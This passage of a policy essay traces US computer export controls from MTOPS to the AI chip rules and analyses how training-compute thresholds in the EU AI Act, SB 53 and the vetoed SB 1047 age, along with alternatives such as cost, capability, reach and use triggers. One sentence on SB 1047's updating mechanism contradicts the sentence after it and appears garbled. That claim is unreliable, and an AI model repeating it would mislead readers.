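When a buyer joined servers with a standard network, the rules counted only the fastest server in the cluster. In an example from the Bureau's guide, an ordinary processor of the time that performed 0.0052 trillion operations a second scored 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156. A server with four of these processors scored 0.00624, and so did a cluster of a thousand such servers. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed, joined by the company's own specialised network, scored about 1.6 and needed a licence.

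The Bureau had given up on controlling clusters. In its rule, it acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world, and it aimed the controls at specialised machines that the government could still track. This approach was more honest but also narrower, since the Bureau no longer tried to keep high-speed computing in general from other countries, only the kind for which clusters were a poor substitute.

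Congress never had to vote on the new measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought it might, but President Bush treated the change as a new level under the existing law and sent Congress a report. GAO complained in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that this report, too, fell short of what the law required. The reporting duty remained in force for more than a decade after MTOPS was dropped, and in June 2017 another president delegated it to the Secretary of Commerce. The new limit soon needed raising as well. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it in December 2009, and the president reported to Congress in February 2011.

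Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the controls were badly misspecified. The controls probably did little direct harm in the last of those years, because the limit had risen so far that few exports needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved 13 computer licences in fiscal year 2005, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, and refused none for tier 3 countries. Officials did waste some effort. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some no longer advanced enough to be worth checking. The larger loss was the protection the controls had once offered, but clusters of computers would have eroded that under any limit on single machines.

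### Chips for AI

The United States returned to hardware limits in October 2022, when it began to require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The limits applied only to chips that combined high computing speed with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, responded by modifying its A100 and H100 into the A800 and H800, which it could sell in China without a licence. The A800 computed as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

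On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that closed the gap. It replaced the test of connection speed with tests of a chip's total computing performance and its performance relative to its size, because if the Bureau had only lowered the old connection limit to 400, Nvidia could have offered a chip at 399. As Winter and Bullock recount, the Bureau waived the usual 30-day wait, and the restrictions applied less than a week after the announcement. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

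In practice it had taken a year, and Nvidia sold the modified chips in China during that time. That was still much faster than the replacement of MTOPS, which came five years after the experts' verdict on it. The Bureau could move this quickly largely because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual round of proposals and public comments, and from most review by the courts. The Bureau can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before it collects comments. Presidents had similar freedom earlier. After the main export control statute lapsed in August 1994, the president kept the regulations in force under an emergency powers law (Federal Register, 1999).

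Few AI laws could use this arrangement. Courts and legislators tolerate it because export controls concern foreign policy and national security, whereas a law like SB 53 imposes duties on domestic companies. The usual procedure is also useful because companies and outside experts can point out mistakes before a rule takes effect.

Officials with this much freedom can loosen a rule as quickly as they tighten it. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July, during trade negotiations with China, it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 the Bureau eased the rules for the H200, a much more powerful chip. The government made these changes because it had changed its mind about how much to sell. They don't show that the limits had stopped measuring what officials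 cared about, and the fact that a faster procedure makes such changes easier doesn't justify them.

### Revision on a schedule

Other laws set dates for revision in advance. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, but the agency has not always kept to that schedule. It set a limit for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of that. It finished the review only after an environmental group from Missouri sued and won a court order. A review clause is much more useful when someone outside the agency can enforce it.

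The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has worked better. It provides for a scientific assessment at least every four years. Governments can then tighten the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list through a procedure called adjustment. An adjustment takes effect about six months after formal notice and binds every member without new ratification. Governments try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban from 1996.

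Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments amended the treaty in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. Like the 1997 computer law, the treaty makes numbers easier to change than categories. Unlike the law's, the treaty's categories have aged very little, because a molecule that destroys ozone does so as effectively today as it did in 1987. Lead, too, is as poisonous as ever. But the number of operations that makes a computer or an AI model dangerous keeps changing, so a schedule for updating numbers solves less of the problem.

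### When a new number is enough

Updating the number is enough as long as the measure still ranks systems in roughly the right order. The Bureau's guide cites the loss of that order as one reason for abandoning MTOPS, whose formula rated ordinary machines too highly compared with specialised supercomputers. Once a harmless computer scores higher than a dangerous one, any limit low enough to catch the dangerous one also catches the harmless one. A regulator can compare scores with performance on the tasks it worries about, and so check for this problem before anyone exploits it.

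Ranking systems correctly does not help if people can build what a rule restricts from parts it doesn't restrict. People got around the MTOPS limits this way by clustering computers, and they could get around a training-compute threshold by combining small models. Officials then have to either count the combination, which may be impossible to observe, or restrict only what they can still control, as the Bureau did in 2006.

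Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), argued that a limit on computer exports makes sense only if some important military task depends on fast computers, some country of concern is able to carry out that task, and the computers have features that make control possible. They proposed checking these conditions before looking for a range in which a limit could be set. If there is no such range, officials should drop the limit, because raising it again would only hide the failure.

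These checks do little good if officials may change only the number. The 1997 law let the president raise a figure that experts no longer trusted, but he had to stretch the meaning of the word "level" if he wanted to use a better measure. This history supports Bommasani and colleagues' advice to provide for replacing metrics. It also supports Winter and Bullock's advice to write the purpose into the statute, since others can then judge whether a new metric serves that purpose.

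## How fast a training-compute threshold ages, and what could replace it

A compute threshold set at the size of the largest training run will be a tenth the size of the largest run about a year and a half later. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a rate at which they grow tenfold in 1.5 years (log 10 ÷ log 4.6). Epoch AI's newer estimate of fivefold growth shortens this to 1.4 years, and a summary by Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold, or 1.7 to 1.3 years. Even at the slowest of these rates, if a bill takes two years to pass, its threshold will be less than a tenth the size of the largest run by then unless its drafters allowed for growth.

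The growth from GPT-4 to Grok-3 fits this rate. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 22 times as many operations to train as GPT-4, released 23 months earlier, or about fivefold growth a year.

Growth in training compute may slow soon. Developers have lengthened their largest training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Unless they add chips faster to compensate, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. A threshold would then take 1.8 years to fall tenfold behind, which gives lawmakers only about five extra months.

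### Two purposes that need different numbers

Raising a threshold fivefold every year would keep it level with the newest models, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that first worried lawmakers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that training becomes more efficient over time, so lawmakers who want to cover a fixed level of capability have to keep lowering the threshold.

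Nobody knows exactly how fast a training-compute threshold ages. The experiments needed to measure efficiency gains at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations set in December 2023 would have to change as follows.

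| Date | To keep up with the largest runs | To keep covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The EU's actual threshold, still at 10^25, lies between them and serves neither purpose well. It covers many models far behind the frontier. Yet on the same assumption, a developer could stay just below it in late 2026 and match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train in 2023, about 13 times as many as GPT-4 took.

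Lowering the threshold would be hard in practice. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in May 2025, and many of them were old or weak. A 2023 model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations is much less capable than a 2026 model trained with the same amount, but a simple threshold treats them alike. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and they suggest that a lower one might also need a cut-off date to exclude older models.

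They give two further reasons for raising the threshold. A capability may become less dangerous as people build defences, some of them with AI, and a regulator has limited staff to assess models. But a staff shortage has no bearing on how dangerous a model is, so raising the threshold for that reason alone would repeat the mistake officials made with MTOPS.

### How many models will be above the line

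To count the models above a threshold, researchers estimate each model's training compute, usually in one of two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the length of the training run. The second multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

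Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model was trained with. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP after looking at releases from companies with enough hardware, test leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. It estimated the compute of many of these models from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute was known. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative.

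That margin matters because nine of the models were less than a factor of two above the line. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the EU threshold. Epoch AI still put Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, because the model outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had reportedly used that much compute. The margins are wider for models with less information. Epoch AI warns in *Data on AI Models* that its speculative entries may be wrong by a factor of 30, while the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

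Forecasts also depend on future investment, which is uncertain. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the industry would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They expect between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26.

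The lower end of the first range looks easy to reach. Epoch AI had found 33 models by mid-2025, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, there would be about 117 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI used a different method to forecast the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. It projected the size of the largest training run each year, assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as in the past, and sampled models from that distribution. Its central forecast is about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A model counts as notable if, for instance, it is highly cited or is the best at some task when it appears. Epoch counts several versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

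The range for the start of 2027, from 10 to 80, comes from a low and a high scenario and is not a confidence interval. In the low scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the data centres they are already building. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions after finding that its central and high scenarios would require an unreasonable amount of electricity.

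Epoch AI's own count from mid-2025 is too early to test this forecast, but it allows a rough comparison. It included two models estimated to be above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 was speculative. The number of models above 10^25 had passed 30 about 27 months after GPT-4 became the first. If models cross 10^26 at the same pace after Grok-3, the number will pass 30 around May 2027. The forecast is therefore plausible, though perhaps a few months early.

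Erben and colleagues made their own forecast of the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI's count had already passed 25. The AI Office would have dozens of times more work at the top of that range than at the bottom, so the EU could not sensibly plan its staffing around these figures.

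### What training compute leaves out

Even an exact count of training operations is now a weaker indicator of what a model can do, mainly because users can get better results from reasoning models by using more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. For instance, the model can try many answers and choose the best. Reasoning models have also sped up progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for other models was 6 points a year.

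Inference compute can also narrow the gap between large and small models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a technique that let a small Chinese model, with about 4 billion parameters, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini by generating many attempts and repeatedly combining them. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

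GPT-5 shows how quickly a company can change the way it trains models. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

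Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, with a wide margin of error. If that is right, GPT-5's final training run was also below the American threshold of 10^26, and a law using that threshold would not have covered OpenAI's new flagship model. Even if OpenAI's next model was well above the threshold, a law that fails to cover a leading model for one generation has a serious gap.

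Other techniques let developers reuse earlier computation. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers, so it gains some of the larger model's abilities without repeating its training. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the larger model uses to produce answers for the small model's training run, but not those used to train the larger model. This is sensible because the larger model exists anyway, but as a result a distilled model may be much more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

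Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model has generated, is even harder to count. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. Suppose a developer has a model generate ten answers for each one it keeps, then trains a new model of the same size on those it kept. Generating the data takes 20 operations per parameter for every token used, so counting it raises the total from 6 to 26. If the developer keeps only one answer in a hundred, counting it makes the total about 34 times as large. The same model could therefore fall on either side of the EU's threshold, depending on whether officials count the computation used to generate its data.

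European law is unclear on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when developers can store the data and use it to train other models, since such data resembles any other dataset. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count. One well-known dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that never disclosed their compute, so no developer who uses it could calculate a complete total.

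Developers can also combine finished models. If someone builds one model out of ten that each took 10^25 operations, it is unclear whether the result should count as 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend using the figure for the largest component, because combining models generally uses abilities the models already had. They accept that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

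Some improvements come after a model's release. Goemans and colleagues call an improvement a "systems gain" if it comes from connecting a model to tools, dividing work among several copies or writing better instructions. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the model found a previously unknown security flaw. Developers can't test for every such system in advance, because customers and attackers build many of them later. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

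Training compute still predicts capability after these developments, but less reliably. Extra inference compute did little for earlier, weaker models, and elaborate systems of tools work best when built around a strong model. DeepSeek used only about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, and the rest went to pre-training. A very large training run is therefore still good evidence that a model will be powerful, but a small one is now much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

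### Raising the threshold or tying it to the largest run

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU use its threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the Commission use its power to add dangerous smaller models to the systemic-risk class by its own decision. They propose raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, what new models can do, and how much more efficient training has become.

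Two reviews a year are reasonable because training compute more than doubles in six months. When experts recommended in 1997 that the MTOPS measure be re-examined every two years, the limit was rising about fourfold over that period, whereas AI training compute grows 25-fold in two years. Training runs often last between two and six months, so frequent changes could catch a developer in the middle of one. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator publish the range in which it expects to set future thresholds.

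Epoch AI's count suggests that 10^26 was too high to cover the intended 10 to 20 models when it was proposed. Only two of the 33 models had estimates above that threshold, although some of the eight without a numerical estimate may also have exceeded it. The threshold fits the aim better in 2026 or 2027, when more models are likely to exceed it. After that, it will cover more models than intended.

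A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid this. Erben and colleagues describe one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year. This is a great advantage for a regulator with a fixed number of staff.

A moving threshold solves the problem of how many models are covered, but it still relies on training compute, which sometimes ranks models in the wrong order. In Epoch AI's data, the largest run as of mid-2025 was Grok-3's, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. It would have covered six models with numerical estimates and possibly some of the eight without. One of the six was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. The threshold would have missed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger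 model from 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run also gives one company a lot of influence. Without Grok-3, the largest estimate would have been Claude Opus 4's 1.5 × 10^26, and the threshold would have been 1.5 × 10^25. Eighteen models with numerical estimates would have been above it. Because of Grok-3, the law would no longer have covered 13 other models, 12 of them made by xAI's competitors, though none had become safer. Basing the threshold on the general trend in large training runs, an alternative Erben and colleagues mention, would reduce the effect of a single run.

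A rule based on the largest known run also depends on companies disclosing their runs. Epoch AI's undated summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, only slightly more than Grok-3. If companies have stopped publishing the size of larger runs, the threshold would stay the same while the technology advanced. Companies could also time their announcements to move the threshold. A regulator would need confidential reports from developers, including reports on runs well below the threshold.

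In the body of their study, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, rather than an automatic formula or fixed review dates. The body's staff would notice when compute stopped predicting capability, which no formula can do. But the threshold would then be only as good as the institution maintaining it. Companies would also be less certain about future changes, and they could still influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

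### Triggers based on money

A law could instead apply to models that cost more than a certain amount to train. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, while Epoch AI says a model trained with that much compute costs tens of millions. Much of the difference may come from what each figure includes. Salaries and failed experiments can cost a great deal, and there is no standard way to divide those costs among models.

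A cost threshold would age a little more slowly than a compute threshold. The cost of the largest training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a threshold set at the cost of today's largest run would be only a tenth of the cost of the largest run after 1.8 years. A dollar's worth of chips delivers about 49 per cent more performance each year, so a fixed cost threshold corresponds to more compute over time, but the increase is much too slow to keep up with the largest runs.

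Legislators can also regulate companies rather than models, which is called entity-based regulation. OpenAI's final training run became smaller with GPT-5, but Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A law based on total spending would have continued to cover OpenAI, whether the money went into a large training run, post-training or experiments.

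A threshold set in money still goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A law that applied to companies spending more than $500 million a year on compute would have missed Anthropic in 2023, and by late 2026 Anthropic was spending at about 80 times that rate. This kind of ageing does less damage than a model dropping out of coverage, because the leading companies would still be covered and the threshold would mainly bring in smaller companies as the industry grew.

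Revenue is a worse measure than spending for this purpose. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet released a product has no revenue from AI, even if its internal models are powerful. Revenue does show whether a company can afford to comply, which is why the three American states use it alongside compute. Spending and revenue thresholds both miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and they become less reliable as efficiency improves.

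*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that a legal threshold gives developers another reason to reduce compute, an expense they already want to cut. American banking law also imposes stricter duties on larger banks, but most companies still want to grow. The threshold's own effect is probably small when the law only requires reports, because saving millions of dollars on computation is already a much stronger incentive.

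### Triggers based on capability, reach and use

A law could instead apply to models that reach a certain score on a test, which is closer to what legislators care about than training compute is. It would cover a small model that had gained its abilities through distillation or better algorithms, without anyone having to lower the threshold each year. Erben and colleagues consider such tests but point out that scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and that a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose or submit a different version from the one it releases.

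Tests also go out of date, because once most new models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish the strongest from the rest. The general tests that Erben and colleagues name as examples, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, cover broad knowledge rather than specific dangers. A score that combines many tests lasts longer, because officials can add harder tests as models improve. But whoever chooses the tests is then in effect rewriting the law, so legislators would have to decide who may choose them and how.

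Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what someone with a given budget could get a model to do within a given time. Developers can't find the most a model could ever do, because users keep inventing new tools for it. The test's result changes as computing gets cheaper, so a model that passes one year may fail the next even if nobody has altered it. This is a reason to repeat the test after release.

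The number of users is useful for a different kind of risk. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose supplementing compute and capability tests with a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly. They are concerned with problems such as bias, which can do widespread harm through a popular model even if its capabilities are ordinary.

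A threshold based on reach becomes over-inclusive as AI spreads, because a user count that is exceptional one year may be normal a few years later. It may also become under-inclusive if people increasingly use AI through other companies' products, or through software agents that call on a model for them, because counting direct users would then miss much of AI's influence. And a regulator can count users only after release, so the threshold would not catch a model that could do great harm in the hands of a few people, or inside the company that built it.

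Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would focus regulation on how people use a model and whether its training data suits that use. In their analogy, small Fiats driven by inexperienced teenagers at 90 miles per hour are more dangerous than a large pickup truck driven carefully at 10, although the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a small model that gives bad medical advice may do more harm than a very large one in a research laboratory.

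That is true of many everyday harms, and compute thresholds do little about them. But the EU's first draft regulated by use, and general-purpose models made that approach out of date before it became law. The comparison also works less well for the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent. A truck can do things a Fiat can't, and legislators worry that the largest models may make new kinds of harm possible. Frazier and Reddie themselves accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

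Regulators could also regulate inference directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none of their thresholds attaches any duty to inference. It also assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. Cloud companies already operate the basic technology for 15 of them. But none would be adequate against a government that runs the models itself, and a cloud company's controls can't reach a model on someone's own computer.

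A numerical limit on inference might age even faster than one on training. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a limit on how much a user may spend on a task would allow ten times as much inference at the same performance after between four months and just over a year.

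| Trigger | What makes it out of date | When officials can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger runs, efficiency gains and abilities added after training | Before training |
| Training cost | The same changes, and cheaper chips | Roughly, before training |
| Company revenue or spending | Growth of the industry, and small companies with powerful models | At any time |
| Capability tests | Top scores becoming common, and dangers that the tests don't cover | After training |
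| Number of users | Wider use of AI, and access through other products | After release |
| Intended use | Models that can do many things nobody listed | Once someone chooses a use |

Combining triggers can help, depending on how legislators combine them. The main duties in the American laws apply only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue test, so if a leading model falls below 10^26 operations, its developer avoids them regardless of revenue. A law that applies when either of two tests is met misses fewer models but covers more harmless ones. The EU's system is closer to this, since the Commission can add a model that falls below the compute threshold.

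### Whether to keep compute as a first filter

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI publication Transformer, defends compute thresholds as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do. Restrictions would apply only to models that later tests show to be dangerous. Without the filter, every start-up might have to pay for expensive tests of models that almost certainly pose no unusual risk. If tests at one level of compute find nothing dangerous, regulators can raise the threshold.

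The article relies on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair generalisation in 2024, but GPT-5 was later an exception. Transformer anticipated the problem because OpenAI had just released its first reasoning models. It suggested also counting other kinds of compute, or covering any model that matched the capabilities of those above the threshold, as some versions of California's SB 1047 did. It admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

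Hyperdimensional argues that there is no good way to maintain a compute threshold. If legislators keep raising it, the law will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If legislators leave it unchanged, the law will eventually cover much of the industry. The essay recommends adapting existing law and developing voluntary standards for testing instead.

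This is a real dilemma, and the arithmetic of the two thresholds supports it. But the claim that raising the threshold achieves little assumes that large companies will keep testing and publishing the results without being required to, even when a competitor is about to release a better model. A law can be useful even if all it does is stop them from giving up a good practice. Leaving the threshold alone is a serious burden only if the duties are heavy. Hyperdimensional would itself allow reporting requirements at the highest levels of compute, so it mainly objects to using compute to decide who faces duties beyond reporting.

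The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to build rules on. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission's power to designate smaller models makes up for the threshold's errors, and that continuous assessment would keep the threshold current. Both replies depend on an active and well-informed regulator. They are much less convincing for the American states, where officials can't add a model that falls below the threshold.

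Much of the disagreement goes away if regulators use compute only to find new dangers early. The first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably come from a company that uses a great deal of compute, even if that model's own training run is not the largest. Later models may reach the same ability with far less compute, but by then officials will know what to look for and can test smaller models for that specific ability, which is cheaper than testing every model for everything. A compute threshold could therefore keep rising with the frontier, while capability tests deal with the dangers officials have already found.

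They would have to design those tests quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only six to seven months behind the best closed models at carrying out cyberattacks and related tasks.

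## What current AI laws say about their own revision

Officials can replace a threshold or test that stops working only if the law gives them the power to. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold and parts of its list of high-risk uses, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California officials can only advise the legislature to change SB 53. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds itself.

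| Part of the law | Who can change it | How quickly | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: threshold of 10^25 operations | European Commission | Up to three months for objections, or six if extended | Duty "when necessary", with no date |
| EU: criteria for designating single models | European Commission | Same | Option |
| EU: high-risk uses within listed areas | European Commission | Same | Yearly check is a duty, change is an option |
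| EU: new high-risk areas | EU legislators | Full legislative procedure | Review every four years is a duty |
| EU: banned practices | EU legislators | Full legislative procedure | Yearly check is a duty |
| EU: definition of "AI system" | EU legislators | Full legislative procedure | Only the general review, due by August 2029 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): compute thresholds | State agency, with a board's approval | Every year from 2027 | Duty |
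| SB 53: which models and developers it covers | State legislature | As long as a bill takes | Yearly advice is a duty, change is an option |
| SB 53: which incidents companies must report | State legislature | As long as a bill takes | Option |
| New York and Illinois: compute threshold | State legislature | As long as a bill takes | Change is an option |

### A European duty without a deadline

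Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary". It does so by delegated act, which changes specified parts of an EU law without a new full legislative procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the word "shall" supports that reading. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and it has no deadline for deciding.

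Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to review the banned practices and the high-risk uses every year, but not the compute threshold. The only scheduled review of the threshold is part of the evaluation of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. If the Commission waited until 2029, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute as when the Act entered into force.

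An outsider would find it hard to make the Commission act sooner. The environmental group that won a court order over the US limit on lead could point to a five-year deadline the agency had missed, but a critic of the 10^25 figure would have to prove that a change was "necessary", which is what people disagree about.

The procedure is reasonably fast. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. These rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that amended the AI Act this year. The largest training runs grow by about half in three months and slightly more than double in six. A determined Commission could therefore keep a threshold roughly current by revising it once a year.

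Before changing the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, the Commission would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Under Article 51(3), the thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising the number as the best models grow. But the article also gives algorithmic improvements as an example of a reason for change, and those are an argument for lowering the number. Legislators left this choice to the Commission.

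A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model below the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to designate it. Article 52 lets the Commission amend the criteria for designation by delegated act. If training compute stopped being a useful measure, officials could rely more on these criteria until legislators replaced the threshold.

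### High-risk uses and definitions

The AI Act's other main list, Annex III, names the uses of AI that count as high-risk in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify a use within these areas if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the amended list of delegated powers, which includes both adding and removing uses.

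The Commission cannot add a new area itself. Suppose AI companions for lonely adults turned out to cause serious psychological harm. None of the eight areas covers private relationships, so the Commission would probably have to ask legislators for a new one. Article 112 requires it to consider new areas only every four years, starting in August 2028, although it can propose one earlier.

The Act's list of delegated powers does not include the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model". The EU's treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and a definition that decides what the whole Act applies to is very likely essential. A failed category therefore has to go back to the Parliament and the Council.

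The 2026 amendments also allow for unknown technology in another way. They added a list of the kinds of AI system that a testing body may seek approval to assess, including a category for "other emerging AI technologies" that the list's other codes don't cover. The Commission can amend this list too. The catch-all works well here because it only helps determine which testing bodies are competent. If the same words determined which companies had duties, developers of unusual systems would have to guess whether the law applied to them.

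### How California gave up its updating power

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations every year to update the compute threshold, along with a lower threshold for models made by further training an existing one. The final text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) would also have required approval of the regulations by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. If the agency failed to act, the old thresholds would have stayed in force.

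The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed had an updating mechanism besides an adjustment for inflation. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote that the final draft had no other mechanism in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the governor's expert group.

However, the agency could hardly have widened the law, only narrowed it, because it could not change the cost condition. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the compute figure would have brought in no new models. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded larger and larger training runs, and the yearly adjustment for inflation would have raised the dollar threshold.

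In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, and he called for adaptability. *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, summarises his concern as premature regulation.

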